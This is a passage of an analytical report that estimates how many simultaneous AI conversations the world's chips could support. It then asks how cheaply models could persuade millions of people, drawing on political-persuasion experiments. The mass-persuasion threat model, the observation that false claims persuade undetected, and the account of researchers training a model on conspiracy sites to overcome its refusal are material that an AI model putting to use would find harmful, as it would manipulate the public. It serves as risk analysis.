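Programming agents offer a third comparison. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model than Kimi K2.6, can support 57.5 agents per chip, or about 4,100 per rack, while writing about 30 tokens a second for each. In the test, the agents' inputs average 27,000 tokens and each agent stays active throughout, with a median pause of about one second while it waits for a tool, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. A person who gets a 1,000-token reply every 140 seconds keeps the model busy for about a quarter of the time. The rack could therefore serve about 17,000 people, and a million would need 58 racks (own arithmetic), if there is room to store the caches of idle conversations.

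These checks use different models, chips and workloads, so they agree only roughly. But each gives an estimate between about 4,000 and 7,000 chips for a million conversations with fairly long replies.

### Faster replies and busy hours

An operator who wants faster replies has to run smaller batches. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives more recent results for the same rack. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, converts them into the number of racks needed for a million conversations.

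| Tokens per second for each person | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Racks for a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13,143 | 70 |
| 74 | 6,866 | 133 |
| 99 | 1,548 | 590 |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 99 tokens a second takmore than eight times as many chips. Text chats would gain little from this, since 35 tokens a second is already much faster than anyone can read. Going slower wouldn't save many chips, because in the earlier test the output per chip was nearly the same at 23 tokens a second as at 36.

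Speed matters more if the model reasons before it answers. A thousand tokens of hidden reasoning would keep the person waiting 29 seconds at 35 tokens a second, or 10 seconds at 99 (own arithmetic). Voice conversations also need fast replies, because people notice even a short silence. SemiAnalysis points to OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. Such a system presumably has to process sound while the person is talking, which would use up some of the idle time that lets one rack serve so many people.

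Demand also varies over the day. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek's service used about 227 servers on average and 278 at its busiest, or 23% more. DeepSeek used the spare servers for research and training at night. An operator averaging a million open conversations would need similar spare capacity, and probably more if everyone lived in the same time zone.

If people send their messages independently, the number arriving each second will usually stay within 2 or 3% of 7,100, so random variation hardly matters at this scale. But if a million people all wrote at the same moment, after a televised debate for example, 18 racks would take over two minutes to answer everyone (own arithmetic). An operator who sends the first message can avoid this by spreading the messages out.

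### Larger models and older chips

Kimi K2.6 is smaller than the leading closed models, whose developers don't publish their designs. Quilici and colleagues suggest Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in, and put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. On a GB200 rack, K3 produces 4,579 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*, about a third of the rate for the smaller Kimi. The comparison is rough because the K3 test used long programming sessions in which most of the input was already cached.

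Prices suggest a similar ratio. Epoch AI says GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin while Kimi is sold close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to run. If a frontier model needs three to four times as many chips, a million conversations would take roughly 210 to 280 racks at the measured rate, or 15,000 to 20,000 chips (own arithmetic).

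A larger model doesn't necessarily need more memory for each conversation. At half a byte per weight, K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes of a GB200 rack, which leaves 12 terabytes for caches, only 7% less than with K2.6 (own arithmetic). K3's caches are also more compact because, according to SemiAnalysis, three quarters of its attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of storing a key and value for every token. The software has to store copies of that summary at intervals so that later requests can resume from them, which uses up some of the saved memory.

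The type of chip matters more than the model. The next table shows how many chips a million conversations would take with Kimi K2.5 or K2.6. The peak rate for the GB200 comes from SemiAnalysis, and the peak rates for the B200 and H200 come from its *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*. The last column is my own arithmetic.

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Chips for a million conversations |
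|---|---|---|
| GB200, in a 72-chip rack | 12,587 | 5,200 |
| B200, in an ordinary server | about 3,900 | 17,000 |
| H200, in an ordinary server | about 1,170 | 56,000 |

The GB200 and B200 are from the same generation, and most of the difference between them comes from how the chips are connected. Kimi has 384 experts, or groups of weights, and uses eight of them for each token. In a small server, each chip has to hold many experts and fetch them for relatively few conversations. In a rack with fast links, the operator can spread the experts over more chips, so each chip holds fewer experts and applies them to tokens from many more users. DeepSeek did the same across many servers, which probably helps explain why its H800s each produced about 1,070 output tokens a second, while the H200s in the table each produced about 130 (own arithmetic). DeepSeek's requests were also shorter, and caching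 reduced the work its chips had to do. Ten thousand chips in one well-connected cluster can therefore hold many more conversations than the same chips spread across small servers.

For very long contexts, the design of the closed model may matter as much as its size. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a September 2026 report by Jason Li found that the wait for the first token grew with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If the wait reflects how much computing each model does, a model like the two Claude models would handle about a sixteenth as many requests at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000, while Kimi handles a fortieth as many. Such a model would need fewer than 300 racks instead of the 700 if it otherwise ran as efficiently as Kimi (own arithmetic).

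## How many conversations could the world's chips run, and how many run today?

Running a million conversations at once takes several thousand chips, and NVIDIA has sold millions. In the same May 2026 analysis that modeled a single rack, Epoch AI counted about 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Together, these chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If they all ran Kimi K2.6 in 72-chip racks, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much input each request had.

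To convert this to conversations, suppose again that each person gets a 1,000-token reply every 140 seconds. With 8,000 tokens of input per request:

20 billion tokens per second ÷ 1,000 tokens per reply = 20 million replies per second

20 million replies per second × 140 seconds = 2.8 billion simultaneous conversations.

The same steps give the other rows of the table (own arithmetic from the second column).

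| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Replies per second | Simultaneous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 20 million | 2.8 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 6 million | 840 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 500,000 | 70 million |

The figure in the top row equals about a third of the world's population. At that rate, the chips could run a 14-minute conversation with everyone alive in about 41 minutes (own arithmetic), if everyone agreed to talk and the chips ran nothing else.

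In practice the number would be much lower. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured, a million conversations need about 73 racks, so the 48,000 racks in Epoch AI's count could hold roughly 660 million. A frontier model that needs three to four times as many chips would cut that to between 170 million and 230 million. The bottom row, however, may be too low, because it assumes that the model rereads all 128,000 tokens before every reply. An operator who kept the caches in chip memory instead could fit about 180 million of them (own arithmetic).

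The rest of the world's chips would add some capacity, but less than you would expect from their 60% share. Many are older chips in small servers, and an H200 in such a server handles only about a tenth as many conversations as a GB200 in a rack. Their memory bandwidth is still useful. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at about 70 million terabytes a second, two and a half times that of the Blackwell racks (own arithmetic).

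### Growth since the end of 2025

In Epoch AI's May model, worldwide inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 660 million would rise to about 2.2 billion by the end of 2026 (own arithmetic). Newer figures suggest that the growth depends on the kind of conversation. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li used an index designed for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It measures how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already cached and about 1,000 new ones to process. Capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

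A companion with months of cached history would put a similar load on the chips, so capacity for such companions probably grew at close to the faster rate. Short chats that the model rereads each time depend more on arithmetic, so capacity for them probably grew more slowly.

ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's findings, gives two reasons for caution. The index measures what the hardware could do in theory, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved about half of that. Growth should also slow down. By Li's estimate, the GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the H200, but NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, will have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300.

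### Why published counts differ so much

Estimates of how many AI workers, agents or copies could run at once range from a few hundred thousand to a few billion. Much of that range comes from different choices about what to count.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI started from two estimates of how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI probably had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip before Blackwell, for running its models, and these could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter more for outside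 customers gives 20 trillion. The combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal one person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 80 million workers. Another method uses software tasks on which the research group METR has tested AI systems and timed people. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get 7 million.

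It also divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, the same kind of division that produced Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and got only about 100,000 workers. For the same chips, the results of the three methods differ by a factor of up to 800 (own arithmetic).

Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough for 31 million conversations with 1,000-token replies (own arithmetic). This assumes all the tokens are output, and the number would be smaller if many are input.

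In *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, Dean (2025) expected the leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, on 6% of its computing power. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, fast enough to produce text for many conversations at once. His more detailed table has 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. The two versions imply total output of about 670 million and 260 million tokens a second, enough for 93 million and 36 million conversations (own arithmetic).

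Most of that speed would be wasted in a conversation, and it reduces the number of copies the chips can run. In Dean's example, a thousand specialized chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The slower setting produces almost 15 times as much text in total (own arithmetic). A company that moved its chips from research to persuasion could therefore run many more copies than Dean's headline number.

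Earlier counts depended just as heavily on the definition of a worker. In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could produce about 3 million tokens a second. He set one person's output at 10 tokens a second, which gave 300,000 copies. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the chips in Davidson's estimate could run 1.8 million copies (own arithmetic).

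The most recent count, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could equip, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. The result is 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

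Because agents can run around the clock, every day, Li and Bye estimate that the frontier agents work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If these agents resemble the ones in NVIDIA's tests, the share of a chip that each one uses could serve about four people in conversation, so the number of possible conversations happens to be almost the same as the number of employees.

The table puts these estimates side by side. The last column, all own arithmetic, assumes 1,000-token replies every 140 seconds.

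| Estimate | Hardware | Published figure | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | The chips that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 copies | about 400,000 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million human-equivalent workers | 31 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's compute in late 2027 | 600,000 to 1 million fast copies | 36 to 93 million |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 | 0.5 to 20 billion output tokens a second | 70 million to 2.8 billion |
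| Li and Bye, frontier models | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 1.9 billion agents | about 8 billion |

Converting the estimates to conversations removes differences in what counts as a worker. The remaining differences come mostly from the amount of hardware and the size of the model. For instance, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's 15 million at the start of 2026, a total reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all 15 million were as productive as OpenAI's, they could run about 970 million conversations (own arithmetic), well within the range of Epoch AI's later estimate.

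Model choice matters even more. The same memory can run between 11 and 58 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with frontier models (own arithmetic). Claims that the world could run "billions" of copies therefore apply to efficient models, and the comparable number for the best models is in the tens or hundreds of millions.

Some counts also include a speed advantage that doesn't apply to conversations. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal website, gives a figure of 6.8 million digital employees and says their output of code and documents could match that of 68 to 680 million people. The site gives agents no such advantage when they operate ordinary desktop software, because they have to wait for menus and windows to load. The same limit applies in a conversation, where they have to wait for the other person.

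### Conversations that already happen

Commercial chatbots already hold millions of conversations at once. In June 2025, ChatGPT handled 2.627 billion messages a day, according to Epoch AI, up from 451 million a year earlier. If replies in a conversation come 140 seconds apart, Little's law gives the number open at an average moment:

2.627 billion messages ÷ 86,400 seconds × 140 seconds ≈ 4.3 million conversations (own arithmetic).

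The least certain part of this estimate is the 140 seconds between replies, which comes from an experiment on political persuasion. People who use ChatGPT to fix a recipe or a spreadsheet may reply sooner, and many ask one question and leave. With a reply every 74 seconds, the estimate falls to 2.2 million (own arithmetic). Either way, one company was already doing as much computing on an ordinary day as a few million persuasive conversations at once would need.

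Epoch AI expected about 4 billion daily messages by September 2025, which would mean 6.5 million open conversations. If the 5.8-fold annual growth had continued until June 2026, there would have been about 25 million open conversations (own arithmetic). That estimate is probably too high, since growth tends to slow once a service has signed up most of the people who want it.

For 2026 the best worldwide figures are in tokens. In its May analysis, Epoch AI cited Google's statement that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms. The newsletter Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion a second. Google's figure very likely counts both input and output. If the worldwide figure does too, and the typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the calculation is:

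5 billion tokens per second ÷ 9,000 tokens per request × 140 seconds ≈ 78 million conversations.

Google's share would be about 19 million conversations (own arithmetic). These numbers measure computing, and far fewer people are chatting at any moment. Many of Google's tokens go to summaries in search results, which people may read without replying.

A growing share of the traffic comes from agents. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* describes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion, with a third category for mixed traffic. If the human share were the same everywhere, people would account for only about 16% of the world's tokens, and the 78 million would shrink to about 12 million (own arithmetic). The true human share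 is probably higher, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, unlike ChatGPT's.

Human use was still growing quickly. On OpenRouter it rose 2.8-fold in the six months to August, while agent use rose 14-fold.

### Why there is a shortage anyway

The worldwide load is equal to 78 million conversations, under 3% of the 2.8 billion that Blackwell chips could hold in theory. A chip shortage is easier to understand under more realistic assumptions. The load is 12% of what the racks could hold at the measured rate, and between 34 and 46% if all the traffic went to frontier models (own arithmetic).

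Companies also can't use all their chips to answer customers. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models in 2025, with the rest going to training and experiments. It also assumed that chips running models average 5% to 30% of their advertised arithmetic speed, well below the 65% in its rack calculation. Demand rises and falls during the day, requests vary in length, and an operator who promises quick replies can't always wait to fill a batch.

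Dean gives a fuller breakdown for a leading company, which he calls a best guess. He estimates that in 2026, 40% of its computing power goes to training runs, 20% to generating training data, 28% to outside customers, and the rest to research and monitoring. He expects the customers' share to fall to 13% by late 2027, because the company would rather use its chips to speed up its own research. A persuasion campaign would then compete for chips with the work the company values most.

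Agents take up much of the rest. Their requests have long contexts, which take the most computing power to process. As the first table shows, such requests reduce the Blackwell fleet's output from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. To estimate possible demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly had a daily budget of $300, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. At those rates, the world's roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply at the longest contexts (own arithmetic).

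Demand is also growing faster than supply. Epoch AI puts growth in capacity at 3.4-fold a year, while token use is growing roughly tenfold, both at Google and across all providers. If engineers send requests of 25,000 tokens, the chips can produce 6 billion output tokens a second. At these growth rates, demand would then overtake supply in about five months on the high estimate and three years on the low one (own arithmetic), so the date is very uncertain.

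The tenfold figure probably overstates the pressure on chips, though. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached text, and that cached tokens accounted for nearly all of agents' relative growth. Cached text needs little arithmetic but a lot of memory, which manufacturers are struggling to supply.

Analysts expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory to meet about 60% of demand by the end of 2027, Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix makes more than half of this memory, expects the shortage to last through 2030. New factories take years to build, and a new buyer can't easily get ahead of existing customers. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and more than 90% of the advanced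 packaging that joins memory to processors.

Power is another limit. Artificial Analysis ranks AI hardware by the number of agents it can run per megawatt, because operators often run short of electricity before money. Dean estimates that a Blackwell chip and its share of the data center draw about 1,700 watts at peak. At the measured rate, a million conversations would need about 9 megawatts, and 100 million would need nearly 900 (own arithmetic), close to the output of a typical nuclear reactor.

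Estimates based on sales also include chips that aren't running. Epoch AI notes that its shipment data don't show how many chips are in use, because some haven't been installed yet, some may never be, and older ones wear out. Li and Bye make a similar point about the agents they discuss, which can't run until the data centers are finished.

By May 2026, a shortage of computing power had led Anthropic to cut customers' quotas at peak hours and offer incentives to use its models at other times. According to Epoch AI, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its annual spending was growing fourfold. Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

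### How large a share a persuader would need

In a shortage, a persuader would compete with other users for chips, and whether it could get enough depends heavily on how many it needs. The table shows that number as a share of the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 (own arithmetic, at the measured rate).

| Simultaneous conversations | Share of racks, Kimi K2.6 | Share of racks, frontier model |
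|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.15% | about 0.5% |
| 10 million | 1.5% | about 5% |
| 100 million | 15% | 44 to 58% |
| 1 billion | about 150% | 440 to 580% |

A million conversations would use a very small share of the world's chip capacity. The persuader would have to outbid a few other customers, or the owner of the chips would have to give up a little other work. A hundred million on a frontier model would have taken about half of the racks, so many companies would have lost capacity they depended on and asked why. If capacity has since grown 3.4-fold, the same campaign would need about 13 to 17% of the total at the end of 2026 (own arithmetic), still far too much to take without affecting other users.

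Peak-hour quotas imply that some capacity is free at quieter times. Chips idle during the American night could run conversations for people in Asia, where it is daytime. But companies already try to fill those hours. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, and Anthropic offers incentives for off-peak use.

The shortage could also turn into a surplus. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power in their main estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Duane McMullen, a reader of their post, objected that prices have been halving every quarter, so the same chips might earn much less. If so, the gap between the two revenue figures would be smaller, but each conversation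 would also be cheaper. If demand grows more slowly than the supply of chips, owners will have idle hardware and a strong reason to rent it to almost anyone who can pay.

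## Does persuasion need an expensive model?

A conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5 costs about an eighth as much as one with Claude Fable 5.2. The number of conversations a persuader can afford therefore depends on how small and cheap a model can be and still change people's minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

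### Size, training and instructions

Commercial models differ in training as well as size, so the researchers also gave the same training in ordinary conversation to open models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights. An open model built with ten times as much computing was about 1.8 points more persuasive. Size made no reliable difference among the commercial models.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give a separate result for each model in the supplement to the *Science* version of their paper. The table shows some of these results. The last three come from a later experiment, so comparisons between them and the rest are rough.

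| Model | Weights | Shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | unpublished | 8.4 |
| Grok-3 | unpublished | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | unpublished | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | unpublished | 11.8 |

The smallest models barely persuaded anyone, but a model with 32 billion weights achieved about 85% of the effect of one with 405 billion (own arithmetic). The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet the newer one was over three points more persuasive. According to the researchers' trend line, a developer would need about a hundred times as much training compute to get the same gain from size alone.

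The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference. Then they trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method added 2.3 points to the open models' effect. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, level with the older GPT-4o but behind GPT-4.5 at 11.4.

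In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says this shows that very small models can match massive proprietary ones. But a large model chose each of the small model's replies from 12 candidates. Output costs five times as much as input on the current top models, so having a large model read 12 candidate replies costs 2.4 times as much as having it write one (own arithmetic). It would probably have been cheaper to have GPT-4o write the replies itself. A smaller model might also be able to choose the replies, but the experiment didn't test this.

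Fine-tuning without a judge may sometimes be enough. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on persuasive arguments and had 835 Americans read personalized texts on ten political questions. Readers of the trained model's texts shifted their attitudes about three times as far as readers of GPT-4's. The model had refused to write persuasively, even in a version modified to refuse less, until the researchers trained it on conspiracy websites.

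I put less weight on this result than on the larger experiments. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas in the 2025 experiments a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted attitudes by six points. The researchers also hadn't published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

Better instructions are the cheapest way to make a model more persuasive, since they add perhaps a few dozen tokens. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions in the 2025 experiments. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction.

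*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. No single factor, including the choice of model, explained a statistically significant share of the differences between studies. But seven studies are too few to rule such factors out, and the model, conversation design and topic together explained most of the variation.

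The models used in these experiments are now old. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen so fast that a cheap model in late 2026 can probably argue about policy at least as well as GPT-4o could in early 2025, but none of the experiments tested such a model.

### AI against expert persuaders

Frontier models have advanced too. The cost estimates are modeled on conversations from a 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who were good at persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

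The researchers found their best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

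| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment and the analysis. The most persuasive individual human shifted them by an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

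For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only a point, which could have been chance.

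An effect of 13 or 14 points is larger than any single model achieved in the 2025 experiments, but better models may not be the only reason. All the AI systems in the contest had instructions to supply information, and the debaters chose issues they expected to persuade people on.

### Why long replies matter

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI systems averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies to about the debaters' length, which brought the average to 55 words, and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. With both changes, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

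The limited AI kept people talking for as many turns, but it made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no significant advantage over humans. Groups that made more claims may also have differed in other ways, but these findings fit the 2025 result that telling models to supply facts worked best.

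The models' claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false. In the 2025 experiments, small models were less accurate than large ones with the same training, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when instructed to use facts and evidence. A cheap model that gets more facts wrong might therefore lose little persuasive power, at least until someone checks its claims. Instructing Llama 3.1 405B to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

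The AI's lead came from writing more text, which is cheap. With 55-word replies, the conversation priced earlier would cost 2.9 cents instead of 12.2 on Fable 5.2, and 0.4 cents instead of 1.6 on Haiku 4.5 (own arithmetic). The longer replies therefore add 4.2 points of persuasion for about nine cents on the expensive model, or just over one cent on the cheap one. By comparison, the researchers paid about £2.80 for 14 minutes of a listener's attention.

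Short replies still persuade more people per dollar. The AI limited to short replies shifted attitudes by about 9.7 points. On Fable 5.2, that is 3.4 points for each cent spent, against 1.1 for the long version (own arithmetic). A persuader would therefore do better with short replies if it has too few chips, and with long ones if it has too few listeners.

The test changed length and delay together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the loss. If most of it came from making people wait, short replies sent immediately would persuade more than delayed ones while using the same amount of computing.

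### What tailoring adds

The gain in persuasion from tailoring each conversation, which the "millions of copies" argument usually depends on, was small in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried giving the model the person's initial rating and explanation of it. They also trained some models on profiles that included age, gender, education and party, and gave the judge similar information. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

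Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites large studies that found little benefit. Dalmiere and colleagues gave GPT-4 similar information and couldn't reproduce the gain. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

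Tailoring's value for money depends on whether the persuader already has the information. Adding 500 tokens of existing notes to a conversation on Fable 5.2 costs about half a cent. If the notes add 0.43 points, that is 0.8 points per cent, compared with 0.45 for longer replies. Researching a stranger on the web costs 28 cents, so the same gain comes to 0.015 points per cent, about a thirtieth of the value of longer replies (own arithmetic). Web research might find more useful information than a questionnaire does, but it would have to be far more useful to justify the price.

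Even a model that knows nothing about a person can tailor its replies to what they write, and this helps at first. In the first of the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 8.8 points, while a 200-word message from the same model shifted them by 6.1. A month later, the shifts were 3.2 and 3.0 points, according to the supplement by Hackenburg and colleagues. The margins of error were wide enough that a real difference could remain, but the extra effect of conversation had clearly shrunk.

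A persuader can write one message and send it to everyone, which weakens the premise that mass persuasion needs millions of conversations. Half the messages in the experiment were personalized, but personalization made so little difference elsewhere that a single text would probably have worked nearly as well. One copy of a model could write that text in about 270 tokens, however many people read it (own arithmetic).

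### A cheap model or a frontier one?

The two Llama models can be compared directly because they had the same training and took part in the same experiment. The larger has 405 billion weights and the smaller has 8 billion, so the larger needs about 51 times as much arithmetic per token. In the second of the 2025 experiments, before any persuasion training, the larger model shifted attitudes by 7.6 points and the smaller by 5.9. The computing needed for one 7.6-point shift with the larger model could produce 51 shifts of 5.9 points with the smaller, nearly 40 times as much total attitude change (own arithmetic).

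The cheap model's advantage is smaller at current prices. The next table shows what $100,000 would buy (own arithmetic). Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.2 weren't in these experiments, so the table uses results from other models. Haiku's stand-in is either Llama 3.1 8B, probably a pessimistic choice, or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Fable's stand-in is the AI systems that beat the debaters. The total is the number of conversations multiplied by the average shift.

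| Model and style | Conversations | Assumed shift (points) | Total shift (million points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, as persuasive as Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 million | 5.9 | 37 |
| Haiku 4.5, as persuasive as GPT-4o | 6.2 million | 11.8 | 74 |
| Fable 5.2, short replies | 3.5 million | 9.7 | 34 |
| Fable 5.2, long replies | 820,000 | 13.9 | 11 |

With long replies, Fable would have to be nearly eight times as persuasive as Haiku to justify its price. If Fable shifts attitudes by 13.9 points, Haiku needs to shift them by only 1.8 to match it per dollar. The table of older models suggests that a model with 4 billion weights could do that.

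Adding up points treats eight people who each move one point as equal to one person who moves eight. That may be reasonable for a close election, where small shifts can tip many undecided voters, but it makes no sense for recruiting an accomplice.

The comparison also assumes that over six million people are willing to talk. Suppose only 820,000 are. Haiku could talk to all of them for about $13,000, and Fable for $100,000. Fable would cost about 11 cents more per person and shift each by an extra 8 points, if Haiku is only as persuasive as the small Llama model (own arithmetic). Anyone who had paid to find those people would probably pay the 11 cents, so a shortage of listeners favors expensive models, unlike a shortage of chips, which favors cheap ones.

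### Lasting influence and costly actions

These figures measure the change in attitude just after one conversation, and most of that change fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after they had talked to a debater, a canvasser or an AI. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

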